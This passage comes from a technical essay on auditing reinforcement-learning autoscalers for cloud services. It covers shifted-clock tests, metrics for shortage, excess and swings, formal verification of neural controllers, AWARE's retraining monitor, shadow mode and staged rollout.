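The retry storm test needs a load generator that reacts to the service, because a recorded trace replays the retries from the original incident whatever the policy does. With live retries, 300 requests a minute can become 900. Nine or ten replicas can clear that load, but eight can't keep up, so the storm may sustain itself, as in Google's account of cascading failures. If the policy adds too few replicas, the service may never recover.

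Passing a scenario once is weak evidence if the traffic or the policy involves any randomness. *PEAS* gives a formula by which testers need about 300 failure-free runs of the same scenario to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Simulation makes that many runs practical. The testers should also run the HPA through the audit, because a condition that a well-configured HPA fails may be too strict.

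Testers should run the policy in the form that operators will deploy. After training with PPO, operators often have the policy always take the most likely action instead of sampling one. If it keeps sampling, a harmful action with a probability of 1% still comes up about 2.4 times an hour.

### What the shifted clock separates

On ordinary days, a policy that scales with load behaves like one that scales by the time of day, so goal misgeneralisation can go unnoticed. The shifted-clock test distinguishes the two by changing only the time the policy receives.

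Suppose traffic is 500 requests a minute from 9:00 to 18:00 and 100 otherwise. A policy that follows only the hour runs six replicas in the daytime and two at night. If its clock is six hours slow, it keeps two replicas until 15:00 real time and misses the SLO at all 1,440 steps between 9:00 and 15:00. It then runs six replicas until midnight, although traffic fell at 18:00. It uses 84 replica-hours a day whether or not the clock is right, so a daily cost report would not reveal the fault.

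A policy that follows only load makes the same decisions in both runs. Many useful policies react to load but also use the hour to add replicas just before nine. With the slow clock, such a policy adds those replicas too late. If it reacts quickly to the jump in load, it clears the queue in about three minutes, or 12 missed steps. The designers wanted the policy to prepare for the morning, so they set a limit of 20 extra missed steps, which lets this policy pass but still fails the one that ignores traffic.

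Testing the policy with a clock that is six hours wrong is useful even if production clocks are never that wrong, because the policy would receive the same inputs if the clock were right and the morning rush came six hours early. This could happen if a sale opened at 3:00. The rush also moves by an hour in universal time when local clocks change for summer, which affects any policy that receives universal time.

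The test detects only dependence on the clock inputs. A policy may rely on the day of the week or some other cue instead, and each cue needs its own version of the test. For KIScaler, the obvious version would feed it the wrong traffic-shape label.

### False alarms

A failed test can also mean that the test is wrong. Directional tests are especially prone to this, because a tester can easily combine input values that never occur together. For example, a tester might raise the request rate from 300 to 500 but leave CPU use at 20%, when the extra requests would use more CPU. Training never included such inputs, so the policy's response to them is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Testers can avoid this by changing the traffic in the simulator and letting it recalculate CPU use, latency and the queue, though the test then depends on the simulator being right.

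Inputs that include past measurements cause subtler problems. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that sets a sending rate from recent bandwidth measurements. Lowering one measurement should normally lower the rate. But if all the others show a rising trend, keeping the rate up is reasonable, so the tester should exclude such histories. Excluding them is sensible, but a tester who excludes cases after seeing them fail can hide a real fault. Recording the reason for each exclusion makes this easier to notice.

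A test's expectation can also be wrong. For example, a test might expect the policy to add replicas whenever latency rises, but an article on the trade site DZone points out that latency can rise because a downstream service is slow. More replicas then do not help, and they may make things worse by opening more connections to a database that is already slow. CPU use usually distinguishes the two cases, since it is high when replicas are overloaded and low when they are waiting for another service.

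Some metrics can't be used to distinguish a processor shortage from a slow database. Straesser and colleagues loaded a single instance until requests timed out and compared several candidate metrics. The ratio of all threads to running threads peaked before most of the others, so it could give early warning of overload. But it rises whenever threads wait, whether for a processor or a database, so an autoscaler that relied on it alone would probably fail the slow-database scenario. More training would not fix that failure, because it would come from the choice of inputs.

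Faults can also come from the service rather than the policy. *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) ran six autoscaling strategies on common microservice benchmarks and traced recurring problems to how engineers had built and deployed the services. The causes included dependencies between services, how errors spread, and the settings of readiness probes, which determine when a new replica can receive traffic. If a probe passes a replica before it can serve requests, any autoscaler will appear to have scaled too late.

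Invariance tests also need a tolerance. A policy that orders whole replicas must switch from four to five at some point, and near it a tiny change in the readings rightly changes the decision. The tolerance should therefore allow a difference of one replica but not five.

### Measuring shortage, excess and swings

Engineers can use pass conditions to find what to fix, but they need metrics to compare two policies that both pass. In *Autoscaler Evaluation and Configuration*, Straesser, Eismann and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches in a guideline for practitioners. It gives step-by-step instructions for defining user behaviour and the traffic patterns to test, and it aims to keep measurements few and short. Engineers then analyse the results qualitatively by looking for seven antipatterns, which are visible signs of misconfiguration, each listed with its possible causes and a suitable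 change of settings. They also use metrics to compare the autoscaler with a baseline or another configuration.

Several faults already described would count as antipatterns in this general sense, such as DDPG's collapse to one replica and the threshold rule's swings between its limits when metrics arrived late. The DZone article describes another, in which new instances took 120 seconds to become ready and the autoscaler started removing instances after a 300-second cooldown. The next spike arrived during the removal, so the service ran short of capacity again, and the cycle repeated about every eight minutes. A test with a single spike would not have revealed this, so an audit should include spikes separated by intervals close to the autoscaler's delays.

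Realistic patterns can also come from recordings. Herbst's doctoral thesis presents a model of how load varies over time and a tool that extracts such models from recorded traces. On ten real traces, each covering two weeks to seven months, the extracted models differed from the recording by 15.2% on average. That is accurate enough for a plausible daily cycle, but a model with this average error could still miss the sharpest peaks.

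With "ready" for the number of replicas able to serve, three simple measures cover most of what the designers care about:

shortage = average of max(need − ready, 0) / need

excess = average of max(ready − need, 0) / need

swing = (replicas added + replicas removed − total rises and falls in need) / hours

Suppose the example service needs four replicas for an hour, and the policy alternates every minute between three and five. The mean replica count matches the need exactly, but the shortage and the excess, averaged over all steps, are each 12.5%, and the swing is 120 replicas an hour.

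These measures calculate need from current traffic and ignore the queue. In the step scenario, five replicas match the new traffic, but a sixth is needed to clear the backlog, and the measure wrongly counts it as 20% excess. Adding the requests the service must clear from its queue to the traffic before calculating need corrects this. A policy that never changes its replica count has a swing of zero or less, however badly it serves users, so the three numbers should be considered together.

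Combining them into one score brings back the problem of weights. Straesser and colleagues used

score = w × failures + (1 − w) × cost / maximum cost

where "failures" is the share of requests that failed in each interval, averaged over intervals, and lower scores are better. An interval with 10 requests therefore counts as much as one with 10,000. The maximum cost is what the services would cost if each ran 20 instances throughout, the highest number observed. With equal weights, the forecaster scored 0.226 and the hybrid 0.231. If the maximum had been 40 instances, both would have scored about 0.166 and the forecaster's lead would have vanished. The choice of maximum acts as a second weight, although it looks like a technical detail.

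### Checking a whole range of inputs

A scenario tests one sequence of inputs, while formal verification can prove that no input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. This is possible for many neural networks because they consist of simple operations. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the common ReLU neuron replaces negative sums with zero.

A toy scaling network shows the method. Let r be the traffic in hundreds of requests a minute and n the number of replicas:

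a = max(0, r − n + 1)

b = max(0, n − r − 2)

output = a − b

A positive output adds replicas and a negative one removes them. The network must never remove a replica when traffic is between 500 and 800 and one to four replicas are running. In that range, r − n + 1 lies between 2 and 8, so a does too. The other sum, n − r − 2, lies between −9 and −3, so b is always zero. The output is therefore at least 2, which proves, without running any tests, that the network meets the requirement for every traffic level in the range.

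If the range extends to eight replicas, a lies between 0 and 8 and b between 0 and 1. These bounds allow outputs from −1 to 8, so they don't show whether the output can be negative, and the program splits the problem into cases. If b is zero, the output cannot be negative. If b is positive, n must exceed r by more than 2, and the program finds an example: with 500 requests a minute and eight replicas, the output is −1. But removing a replica is the right decision there, because five are enough. The counterexample shows the engineer that the requirement was badly stated, because it forbids a correct decision.

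The computation needed for case splitting grows quickly because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) lists 48 neurons for Aurora, a learned controller of internet sending rates. That allows up to 2^48 combinations, about 280 trillion, though good programs rule most of them out early. Checking two decisions in a row takes two linked copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2^96.

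Their tool, whiRL, uses such linked copies to check sequences of decisions. The user supplies the network, the permitted inputs, a rule for which inputs can follow which, and a description of the bad states. The rule may also allow transitions that never occur in practice. In that case, a violation that whiRL finds may be impossible in practice, but if it finds none, none exists within the number of steps checked.

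### What the proofs found

Eliyahu and colleagues checked basic requirements on Aurora, on the video streamer Pensieve, and on DeepRM, the job scheduler from the tests with delayed metrics. They retrained Aurora and adapted the other two to suit the tool, so the results apply to these variants.

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On a clear network, eventually change the sending rate | No violation in up to 10 steps |
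| Aurora | On a clear network, eventually raise the rate | Violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, lower the rate at once | Violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation in up to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | On a fast connection, eventually leave the lowest quality | Violated |
| Pensieve | On a slow connection, eventually leave high quality | No violation in up to 8 steps |
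| DeepRM | With half the cluster free, start one of five small jobs | Probably held |
| DeepRM | With the whole cluster free, start a single large job | Probably violated |
| DeepRM | With the cluster full, start none of five small jobs | Violated |
| DeepRM | With the cluster full, start none of five large jobs | Violated |

Some entries are marked "probably" because the paper names the small-job requirement as the one that held but describes the large-job requirement. A later result supports the small-job reading. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) proved that when DeepRM's queue contains identical jobs, the network always prefers starting job 2 to waiting, however full the cluster is. DeepRM therefore correctly starts a job when half the cluster is free, but also tries to start one when nothing is free.

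An ordinary benchmark would probably not reveal DeepRM's fixed habit of trying to start a job on a full cluster, but the habit may be harmless. In the delay tests by Khilji and colleagues, the test program did nothing when a chosen job did not fit. If DeepRM's training handled such choices the same way, trying to start the job had the same effect as waiting, so training would not have discouraged it. The habit would become a fault on a system that returned an error or put the job somewhere else.

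Finding no violation in up to 8 steps is also weaker than a proof, because a longer run might contain one. Amir and colleagues closed this gap with k-induction. To prove that a controller eventually does the right thing, they look for k bad states in a row, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, no run of any length can stay bad for k steps. With k = 5, they proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy packet loss.

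They also report a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate on a clear network, whereas the earlier study found that it violated this requirement. The paper does not explain the difference. The two studies could have checked separately trained networks, and a proof applies only to the exact weights checked. A scaling policy would likewise need a new proof after every retraining.

Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward, then searched for the conditions under which each copy failed to slow down despite packet loss. Some copies failed only when the highest recent loss reading was at least twice the lowest, while others failed once the readings passed a certain level, a difference that could not be detected from the training reward.

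### From single points to comparisons

Many of these requirements concern extreme conditions that an expert chose by hand. Zangooei and colleagues instead check a relation between two decisions across a wide range of inputs:

for every input x and every permitted change s: f(policy(x), policy(x + s)) ≤ d

Here f compares the two actions and d is the tolerance. If s may be any small change and f is the size of the difference, this is an invariance test applied to every input in the range. If s may only raise one input and f measures movement in the wrong direction, it is a directional test. Their tool, diffRL, links two copies of the network and runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. The example service has five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two. The requirement that more traffic never leads to a lower action takes 10 queries because it forbids 10 pairs,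 such as "add two" at lower traffic and "remove one" at higher traffic.

The clearest failure came from CMARS, a policy that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In one lightly loaded situation, changing the inputs by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed its allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. An autoscaler with the same fault would jump from one replica to nine when traffic was light because of a rounding error. Random tests could easily miss this fault because it may affect only a tiny part of the input space.

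For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues compared networks with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters. The two earned nearly identical rewards, but with the smaller one, the verifier left about 45% fewer queries unanswered at the ten-minute time limit. A team that wants proofs therefore has good reason to try a small network first. Longer training did not always help. Some requirements that held at one point in training failed later, and a few violations remained at the end. The check was also lenient, counting a drop in video quality as a violation only if it spanned at least three of the six levels.

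All three of Aurora's requirements held when each input was limited to 70% of its range, and all three failed over the full range. Aurora has nine inputs here, so 70% of each range covers only 0.7^9, or 4%, of the possible combinations. Real inputs are not spread evenly, though, and most of them may well fall in the middle of the range. For Pensieve, at least, the narrower ranges leave out both extremes, and in autoscaling, overload happens at the extremes.

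None of the three systems was an autoscaler. Zangooei and colleagues suggest FIRM as a candidate and expect its network to be small enough, but they did not test it. One rule they propose is that FIRM should allocate fewer resources as utilisation falls. Utilisation also falls when requests wait for a slow database, so an engineer would first have to decide which cases the rule should cover.

A verifier's pass-or-fail result is also a poor guide for training, because it doesn't show how close a policy came to passing. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier methods in *C3* and build formal certificates into the training of congestion controllers. Engineers can also guide training by adding counterexamples to the training data.

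Verification leaves out everything around the network, including late metrics, failed start-ups and the behaviour of users. The tools described here also assume that the policy always takes its preferred action. A policy that never changes the replica count passes every invariance and directional check. Only minimum competence tests, such as the step and the ramp, would detect this failure.

### Policies that people can read

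When a policy is hard to interpret directly, an engineer can sometimes study a simpler copy of it. Metis, a system for interpreting learned network controllers, imitates a trained neural network with a decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For the example service, one branch might add two replicas if CPU use is above 80% and no replicas are on order. An engineer can quickly spot a branch that starts by checking the hour of the day.

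However, the tree may not always match the network it copies. Zangooei and colleagues cite a faithfulness of only 84% for Metis. At that rate, the tree and the network would disagree on about 38 of the example service's 240 decisions an hour. As in the tests with corrupted inputs, whether this matters depends on which decisions they are. The tree is trained on few examples of rare situations, so it may be least faithful in the scenarios the audit focuses on.

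A tree is therefore useful for forming suspicions about the real policy, which engineers can then test on the policy itself. If they want guarantees from the tree, they should deploy it instead of the network and accept any performance it loses. They could measure that loss by comparing the two models' scores in the scenario audit.

Other designs make the policy readable from the start. *HPAQT* (Mayerhofer, Morichetta and colleagues, 2025) proposes an interpretable autoscaler based on reinforcement learning. The lookup table in the Rossi autoscaler is an older example. A table for the example service, with ten replica counts and CPU use in steps of 10%, would have 110 rows. An engineer could read them all in an afternoon. A short program could compare 100 pairs of neighbouring rows to check that, at any given replica count, higher CPU use never makes the policy order fewer replicas.

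Such a table is easy to check because it is coarse. It can't distinguish a queue of 10 requests from a queue of 1,000 if both keep the processors fully busy, and each added input multiplies the number of rows. If the policy keeps learning in use, as the Rossi autoscaler normally does, the actions in the table may change after engineers have approved them. A program can repeat the neighbouring-row check after every update and reject any change that fails it.

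## Trials on running clusters

Simulators usually leave out much of what happens on a real cluster, such as replicas restarting unexpectedly, readings failing to arrive, and other programs acting on the same service. Cluster trials include these events but run in real time. The main experiments on AWARE, a learned autoscaler, ran for about 60 days.

### What a cluster adds

Straesser and colleagues recorded what happened when services became overloaded on a cluster with six worker machines. Their monitoring program collected measurements every 30 seconds. Each collection took as little as 0.2 seconds, but up to 10 seconds under overload, when autoscaling most depends on the measurements. Some readings never arrived, and others wrongly showed zero CPU use.

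A separate health monitor restarted instances that responded too slowly, and in one 24-hour run it did so 486 times, or about once every three minutes. Most autoscalers receive no information about these restarts, so they treat capacity that is temporarily missing as available. Newly started instances also perform differently from ones that have been running for a while.

The most misleading case involved a gateway that received every request first. When the gateway was overloaded, it forwarded fewer requests, so CPU use fell in the services behind it. The reactive autoscaler sometimes removed instances from those services as a result. Once the gateway recovered, the full traffic reached services that had just lost capacity.

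A software update can suddenly make a learned policy outdated. Suppose a new release of the example service needs 25% more processing per request, which lowers each replica's capacity from 100 requests a minute to 80. CPU use rises, so the HPA adapts. But a policy that uses only the request rate, and has learned to run five replicas at 450 requests a minute, will still run five. Those replicas can now handle only 400 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 50 requests a minute for as long as the traffic lasts.

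### How much a trained policy loses when conditions change

Qiu and colleagues made the fullest early measurements in 2023, when they tested FIRM's learned policy before building AWARE to address its weaknesses. They chose 16 workloads, including image processing, web serving and file compression, to represent 89 industrial uses. They ran these on five four-core machines in a public cloud, with traffic from two weeks of Microsoft Azure records. They trained each policy until it converged, changed the conditions, and trained it to convergence again.

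| Change | Average fall in reward | Episodes of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A different application | 45.6% | about 230 |
| From low to high load | 21.8% | about 107 |
| From high to low load | 19.9% | about 98 |
| Larger files | 12.8% | about 70 |

Other changes to the size of the work, such as larger images or database tables, lowered the reward by 15.6% to 19.9%. Each episode had 100 steps, so at the example service's pace of one decision every 15 seconds, 230 episodes would take four days, even though the policy for the new application started with the old policy's network weights.

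FIRM's reward combines SLO performance with utilisation, so these percentages don't directly measure how much service worsened. The fall in reward after a drop in load may largely reflect idle machines, while the fall after a rise may reflect slow requests. A light load can also lower the best achievable reward, since even the smallest allocation may be partly idle, so some of the loss could occur under any controller. Running the HPA through the same changes would have shown how much.

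Learning from scratch on a live service did much more harm. Qiu and colleagues compared the first 400 training episodes with rule-based scaling of the same workloads. The rule-based scalers were the HPA, which sets the number of replicas, and the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), which sets how much CPU and memory each replica gets.

| Episodes | SLO violations, relative to the rules | CPU utilisation, relative to the rules |
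|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 times | 32.3% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 times | 42.9% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 times | 22.1% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 times | 10.0% lower |

The rules had only five violations per 100 episodes, while the policy had about 280 in the first 100, a ratio of about 56. This ratio is imprecise because the rules had so few violations. If they had had seven, it would have been 40. The policy still clearly did worse. It wasted more capacity than the rules and missed the SLO far more often, so it was adding and removing capacity at the wrong times.

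### AWARE's remedies

AWARE keeps FIRM's policy design and adds three mechanisms. Qiu and colleagues tested each of them on a larger cluster of 11 physical machines.

The first, bootstrapping, leaves the HPA and VPA in control at the start while the policy learns from records of their decisions. The policy then takes over and continues training on the live service. AWARE had 16.9 times fewer SLO violations before convergence and 47.5% higher CPU utilisation than a policy that explored from the beginning. This method suits algorithms that can learn from another controller's decisions, such as DDPG. PPO needs data from its own policy, so the researchers suggest it could instead practise in a simulator built from the records.

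The test for handing over control looks weak. AWARE switches from the rules to the learned policy when the average recent reward reaches a threshold. The researchers set this at 130, roughly what the rules earned, and found that with a higher threshold the switch never happened because the measured reward never reached it. This implies that the measured reward is the rules' own, in which case reaching 130 is not evidence that the policy has learned to match them. Scoring the policy separately on held-out traffic before the switch would be safer.

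The second mechanism monitors a policy after release. At the end of each episode, AWARE compares the mean and spread of recent rewards with preset limits and resumes training if the mean is too low or the spread too wide. In 100 tests with random sequences of the changes above, this cut SLO violations to about a third of a frozen policy's and raised the reward by 8.6%. A tighter limit made AWARE retrain constantly. During retraining, the policy normally experiments on live users, but operators of critical services can return control to the rules.

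The third mechanism helps a policy adapt to a new application. A second network summarises 20 of the policy's best episodes on that application as a list of 64 numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input. With this summary, policies adapted 5.5 times faster than with FIRM's method of reusing old weights. Qiu and colleagues trained the network on 800 synthetic applications and tested it on 200 others, but they built all 1,000 from the same 16 building blocks, so the test covers new combinations of familiar blocks. They acknowledge that applications unlike those in training would still require retraining.

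### Monitoring that does not depend on the reward

AWARE uses only the reward to decide when to retrain, so any flaw in the reward also affects its monitor. With the illustrative weights used earlier, FIRM's reward is 1.50 per step for a service that meets its SLO at 50% utilisation and 1.55 for an overloaded service that misses its SLO. Over a 100-step episode, the return rises from 150 to 155 as the service becomes overloaded, and the monitor treats this as an improvement. When the overload ends, the return falls by 5, about the size of drop that started retraining in AWARE's tests.

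Operators can avoid this by monitoring signals that don't depend on the reward formula. The most direct is the share of user requests that fail or take too long, counted at the load balancer. It covers both because a failing service can look unusually fast if operators measure only latency. In the cluster that Straesser and colleagues studied, normal responses took at least 2.5 seconds, but an overloaded service sometimes returned errors faster than that.

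Other useful signals are the cost of the running replicas, the number of scaling changes per hour, and the gap between the policy's replica count and the count the HPA would set. Operators can also check whether current inputs are within the training range. If the example policy was trained on 100 to 500 requests a minute, a reading of 800 should trigger an alert before users notice a problem.

An alarm that uses a different formula from the reward helps little if both rely on the same faulty measurements. If the metrics server returns zeros, for example, both may be wrong. Test requests sent from outside the cluster at regular intervals provide a check that doesn't rely on that server.

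### What the policy cannot observe

In *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied two PPO autoscalers on real and synthetic workloads. They traced unstable policies and worse performance to three causes. The policies generalised poorly when the workload or system changed, interference from the orchestration platform hid the effects of their actions, and metrics arrived late or were unreliable.

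Asadi and colleagues argue that these causes together make autoscaling a partially observable problem. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the policy's inputs contain everything relevant to the next decision. Suppose CPU use in a service falls from 70% to 40%. The policy should remove replicas if users have left, but keep them if an overloaded gateway is holding requests back. A policy that receives only the CPU reading must act the same way in both cases, so more training with the same input cannot fix the error.

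The policy needs more information, such as the length of the gateway's queue or a memory of recent readings. *Learning to Remember*, the 2026 study of serverless functions, gives its policy the last eight minutes of measurements. The trained policy placed about 85% of its attention weight on the latest three minutes. The variant mentioned earlier that saw only the latest minute had about a third more latency on average, but it also ran far fewer replicas, and the researchers had not retrained it for the shorter input. The test therefore does not separate the value of memory from the value of extra capacity.

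Memory also can't make up for information that was never measured. If the data don't include the gateway's queue, eight minutes of CPU readings may be as ambiguous as one. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend designing the policy around the system it runs in, rather than relying only on better algorithms.

### Frozen policies on live clusters

*Learning to Remember* tested its policies with exploration turned off, for 1,000 one-minute steps per run, or nearly 17 hours. One cluster spread 16 processor cores over four worker machines, and the other had all 16 in one. With five seeds on each, the average latency was 21.9 milliseconds on the first cluster and 24.3 on the second. The training recipe worked with both layouts, but the researchers trained separate policies for each cluster, so these results don't show whether a policy trained on one would work on the other.

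The comparison with other autoscalers needs more care because they did not all receive the same load. The policy could admit two or three times the recorded traffic. KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on that here scales to a fixed request rate per replica, received matching extra load, but the HPA did not. The table shows single runs on the second cluster.

| Controller | Traffic | Average replicas | Average latency |
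|---|---|---|---|
| HPA, 50% target | As recorded | 1.5 | 58.8 ms |
| Learned policy | As recorded | 8.9 | 27.0 ms |
| Learned policy | Up to three times as much | 23.6 | 22.0 ms |
| KEDA | Matched to the policy's | 47.8 | 21.6 ms |

On recorded traffic, latency under the policy was less than half that under the HPA, but the policy used almost six times as many replicas. An HPA with a lower target might have produced the same trade-off. The HPA also waited only 30 seconds before removing replicas, instead of the Kubernetes default of five minutes, so it removed capacity sooner between bursts.

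The paper reports that the policy used 75% fewer replicas than KEDA at almost the same latency. That figure compares KEDA's run on one set of days with the policy's average over other days, and average load in the study differs by up to 4.7 times between sets of days. On the same days, the policy used about half as many replicas as KEDA. This is still a large saving, but doubling KEDA's target rate per replica might achieve much of it without training.

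Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, froze each policy after training, recorded a digital fingerprint of it, and rejected any run that loaded a different policy. An operator could use the same check to confirm that the policy in service is the one that passed the tests.

ARGOS runs a service that maps how people move through a city. When the cluster has no spare capacity, it adjusts how much of the city to cover, how much data to sample and how often to refresh the map. It does not change replica counts. In controlled tests on three machines, a simple threshold rule averaged a reward of 0.46 per decision, compared with 0.39 for the policy learned with PPO, 0.38 for the one learned with DQN and 0.23 for fixed middle settings. The learned policies beat the rule only under sustained pressure, when they scored 0.26 to 0.33 and the rule scored almost zero.

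The researchers then ran 30 live trials of 30 minutes each, giving every controller the same incoming requests. PPO beat the fixed settings in all ten pairs and DQN in eight. The live trials didn't include the threshold rule, so they don't show whether replacing such a rule would bring any gain.

The trials offer some evidence that frozen policies can still work when conditions change. After training the policies, Mateos-Bravo and colleagues corrected the program that assigns work to machines, but they did not retrain the policies. The policies had also trained with one request at a time but handled up to eleven in the live trials. The only violations in almost 63,000 recorded decisions were 21 late map updates, all under learned policies. This result is partly due to ARGOS's safeguards, which keep every setting within the customer's limits and block actions that would add load when a machine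 is nearly full.

### Shadow mode

Before letting a policy control a service, operators can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records its decisions while another controller runs the service. *VERA*, which sets memory limits for scientific programs, used this method for 100 runs on a live Google cluster. Every program kept its original limit, and the researchers counted a failure whenever memory use exceeded the limit the policy would have set.

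By this count, the version of the policy that saved the most memory would have recovered 31.6% of the unused memory and caused one program to fail. The VPA's recommendations would have caused 30 failures and raised the limits on average, but the VPA relies on past runs, and many of these programs had none. Two other versions of the policy would have caused no failures, but even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence.

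All these failures are hypothetical, because nobody knows how the programs would have behaved under the lower limits. A program that runs short of memory may slow down before it fails. One of the policy's inputs is a warning signal that rises when a program has trouble getting memory. Because the original, looser limits stayed in force, the policy's cuts could never trigger that warning. The real failure count could therefore be higher or lower.

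The problem is more serious for replica counts. Suppose the HPA runs the example service on six replicas at 400 requests a minute, and the policy in shadow mode proposes removing one. The replica count doesn't change, so 15 seconds later the policy receives nearly the same readings and proposes removing one again. After an hour, the log contains 240 identical proposals. It doesn't show whether the policy, with real control, would have stopped at five replicas, which would be sensible, or continued down to one, which would be a disaster.

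Shadow mode can reveal crashes, missing inputs, slow decisions and proposals plainly wrong for the current situation. It also records real traffic, which engineers can replay in a simulator where, unlike in shadow mode, the policy's actions take effect. Replay works except during an overload, when retries make the traffic depend on the number of replicas.

*BatchBench*, a benchmark for batch jobs proposed in May 2026, proposes using shadow mode on cloud platforms that don't let testers replace the built-in autoscaler. It would also check those results, where possible, against runs in which the tested policy has real control. That comparison could show how far shadow results can be trusted, but *BatchBench* is so far a design with no results.

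### Giving the policy control in stages

After shadow mode, operators usually give the policy a small share of the traffic. AWARE skips this stage and goes from rules in full control to a policy that explores on the whole service. For a large service, operators can send perhaps 5% of requests to a separate group of replicas that the policy manages, and compare that group with the rest.

The operators of a small service learn almost nothing from a 5% trial. If the example service gets 400 requests a minute, 5% is 20, which one replica can easily handle, so the policy never has to make a difficult decision. Its operators would do better to let the policy manage all the traffic for a few supervised hours, then alternate between the policy and the HPA on comparable days. Either trial covers only the events that occur during it, so scenario tests are still necessary.

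Limiting how quickly a policy can scale reduces the damage a bad decision can do. The company whose service Straesser and colleagues studied allowed at most five new instances a minute and at most two removals every five minutes. In the earlier scenario with missing metrics, a policy could cut the example service from six replicas to one in 45 seconds. Under the company's limit, four would remain. At 500 requests a minute, the queue would then grow by 100 a minute instead of 400. The limit also slows the removal of idle capacity after every peak.

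A narrower set of actions can have a similar effect. The policy in *Learning to Remember* chooses one of four CPU targets for the HPA, which sets the replica count, and decides whether to admit extra traffic. Even its worst choice leaves a working autoscaler in place, though possibly under three times the recorded load. The research agenda *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) gives late measurements and slow start-up as reasons that such constraints and human oversight remain important in practice.

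The last safeguard is to switch automatically to a simple rule when an independent alarm goes off or the policy's inputs fail. The rule needs inputs that still work. When application metrics were missing for a minute or more, one of the autoscalers that Straesser and colleagues tested switched to scaling on CPU use, which the platform measured more reliably.

Falling back to a rule doesn't restore the service immediately. Suppose the policy has left one replica to handle 500 requests a minute, and the HPA takes over with a 70% CPU target. The replica's CPU use can't rise above 100%, so the formula gives only two replicas. Once the second is ready, the formula gives three, and then five. Each round takes at least a minute, so at least 900 more requests join the queue before capacity matches the traffic. Enforcing a minimum replica count from the start prevents much of this damage, while the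 fallback can only limit it.

### What companies use

Google's Autopilot is the best-known production autoscaler with a learned part. According to Qiu and colleagues, it chooses among several variants of an algorithm that sets a job's resources from a sliding window of recent use, picking the variant that would have performed best on that job in the past. The learned part therefore chooses between rules that engineers wrote, which limits the mistakes it can make. Qiu and colleagues also cite research that found Autopilot could be unstable because it misjudged how many replicas a job needed.

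Work aimed at industry also tends to keep a conventional goal. Zou, Lu and colleagues designed *OptScaler* to hold resource use at a chosen level, as the HPA does, and they warn that forecast-based autoscalers can make mistakes when their forecasts are wrong. Flunkert and colleagues describe forecasting heuristics at Amazon that likewise leave the final step to a formula.

No published evidence shows a fully learned scaling policy in wide use. Asadi and colleagues called production adoption of reinforcement learning for autoscaling "negligible" in October 2025, and Khilji and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that reinforcement learning for running services "is not used in production at scale". Even AWARE, whose title refers to production cloud systems, reports results from synthetic applications and replayed traffic on a test cluster. Some companies may use fully learned policies without publishing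 about them.
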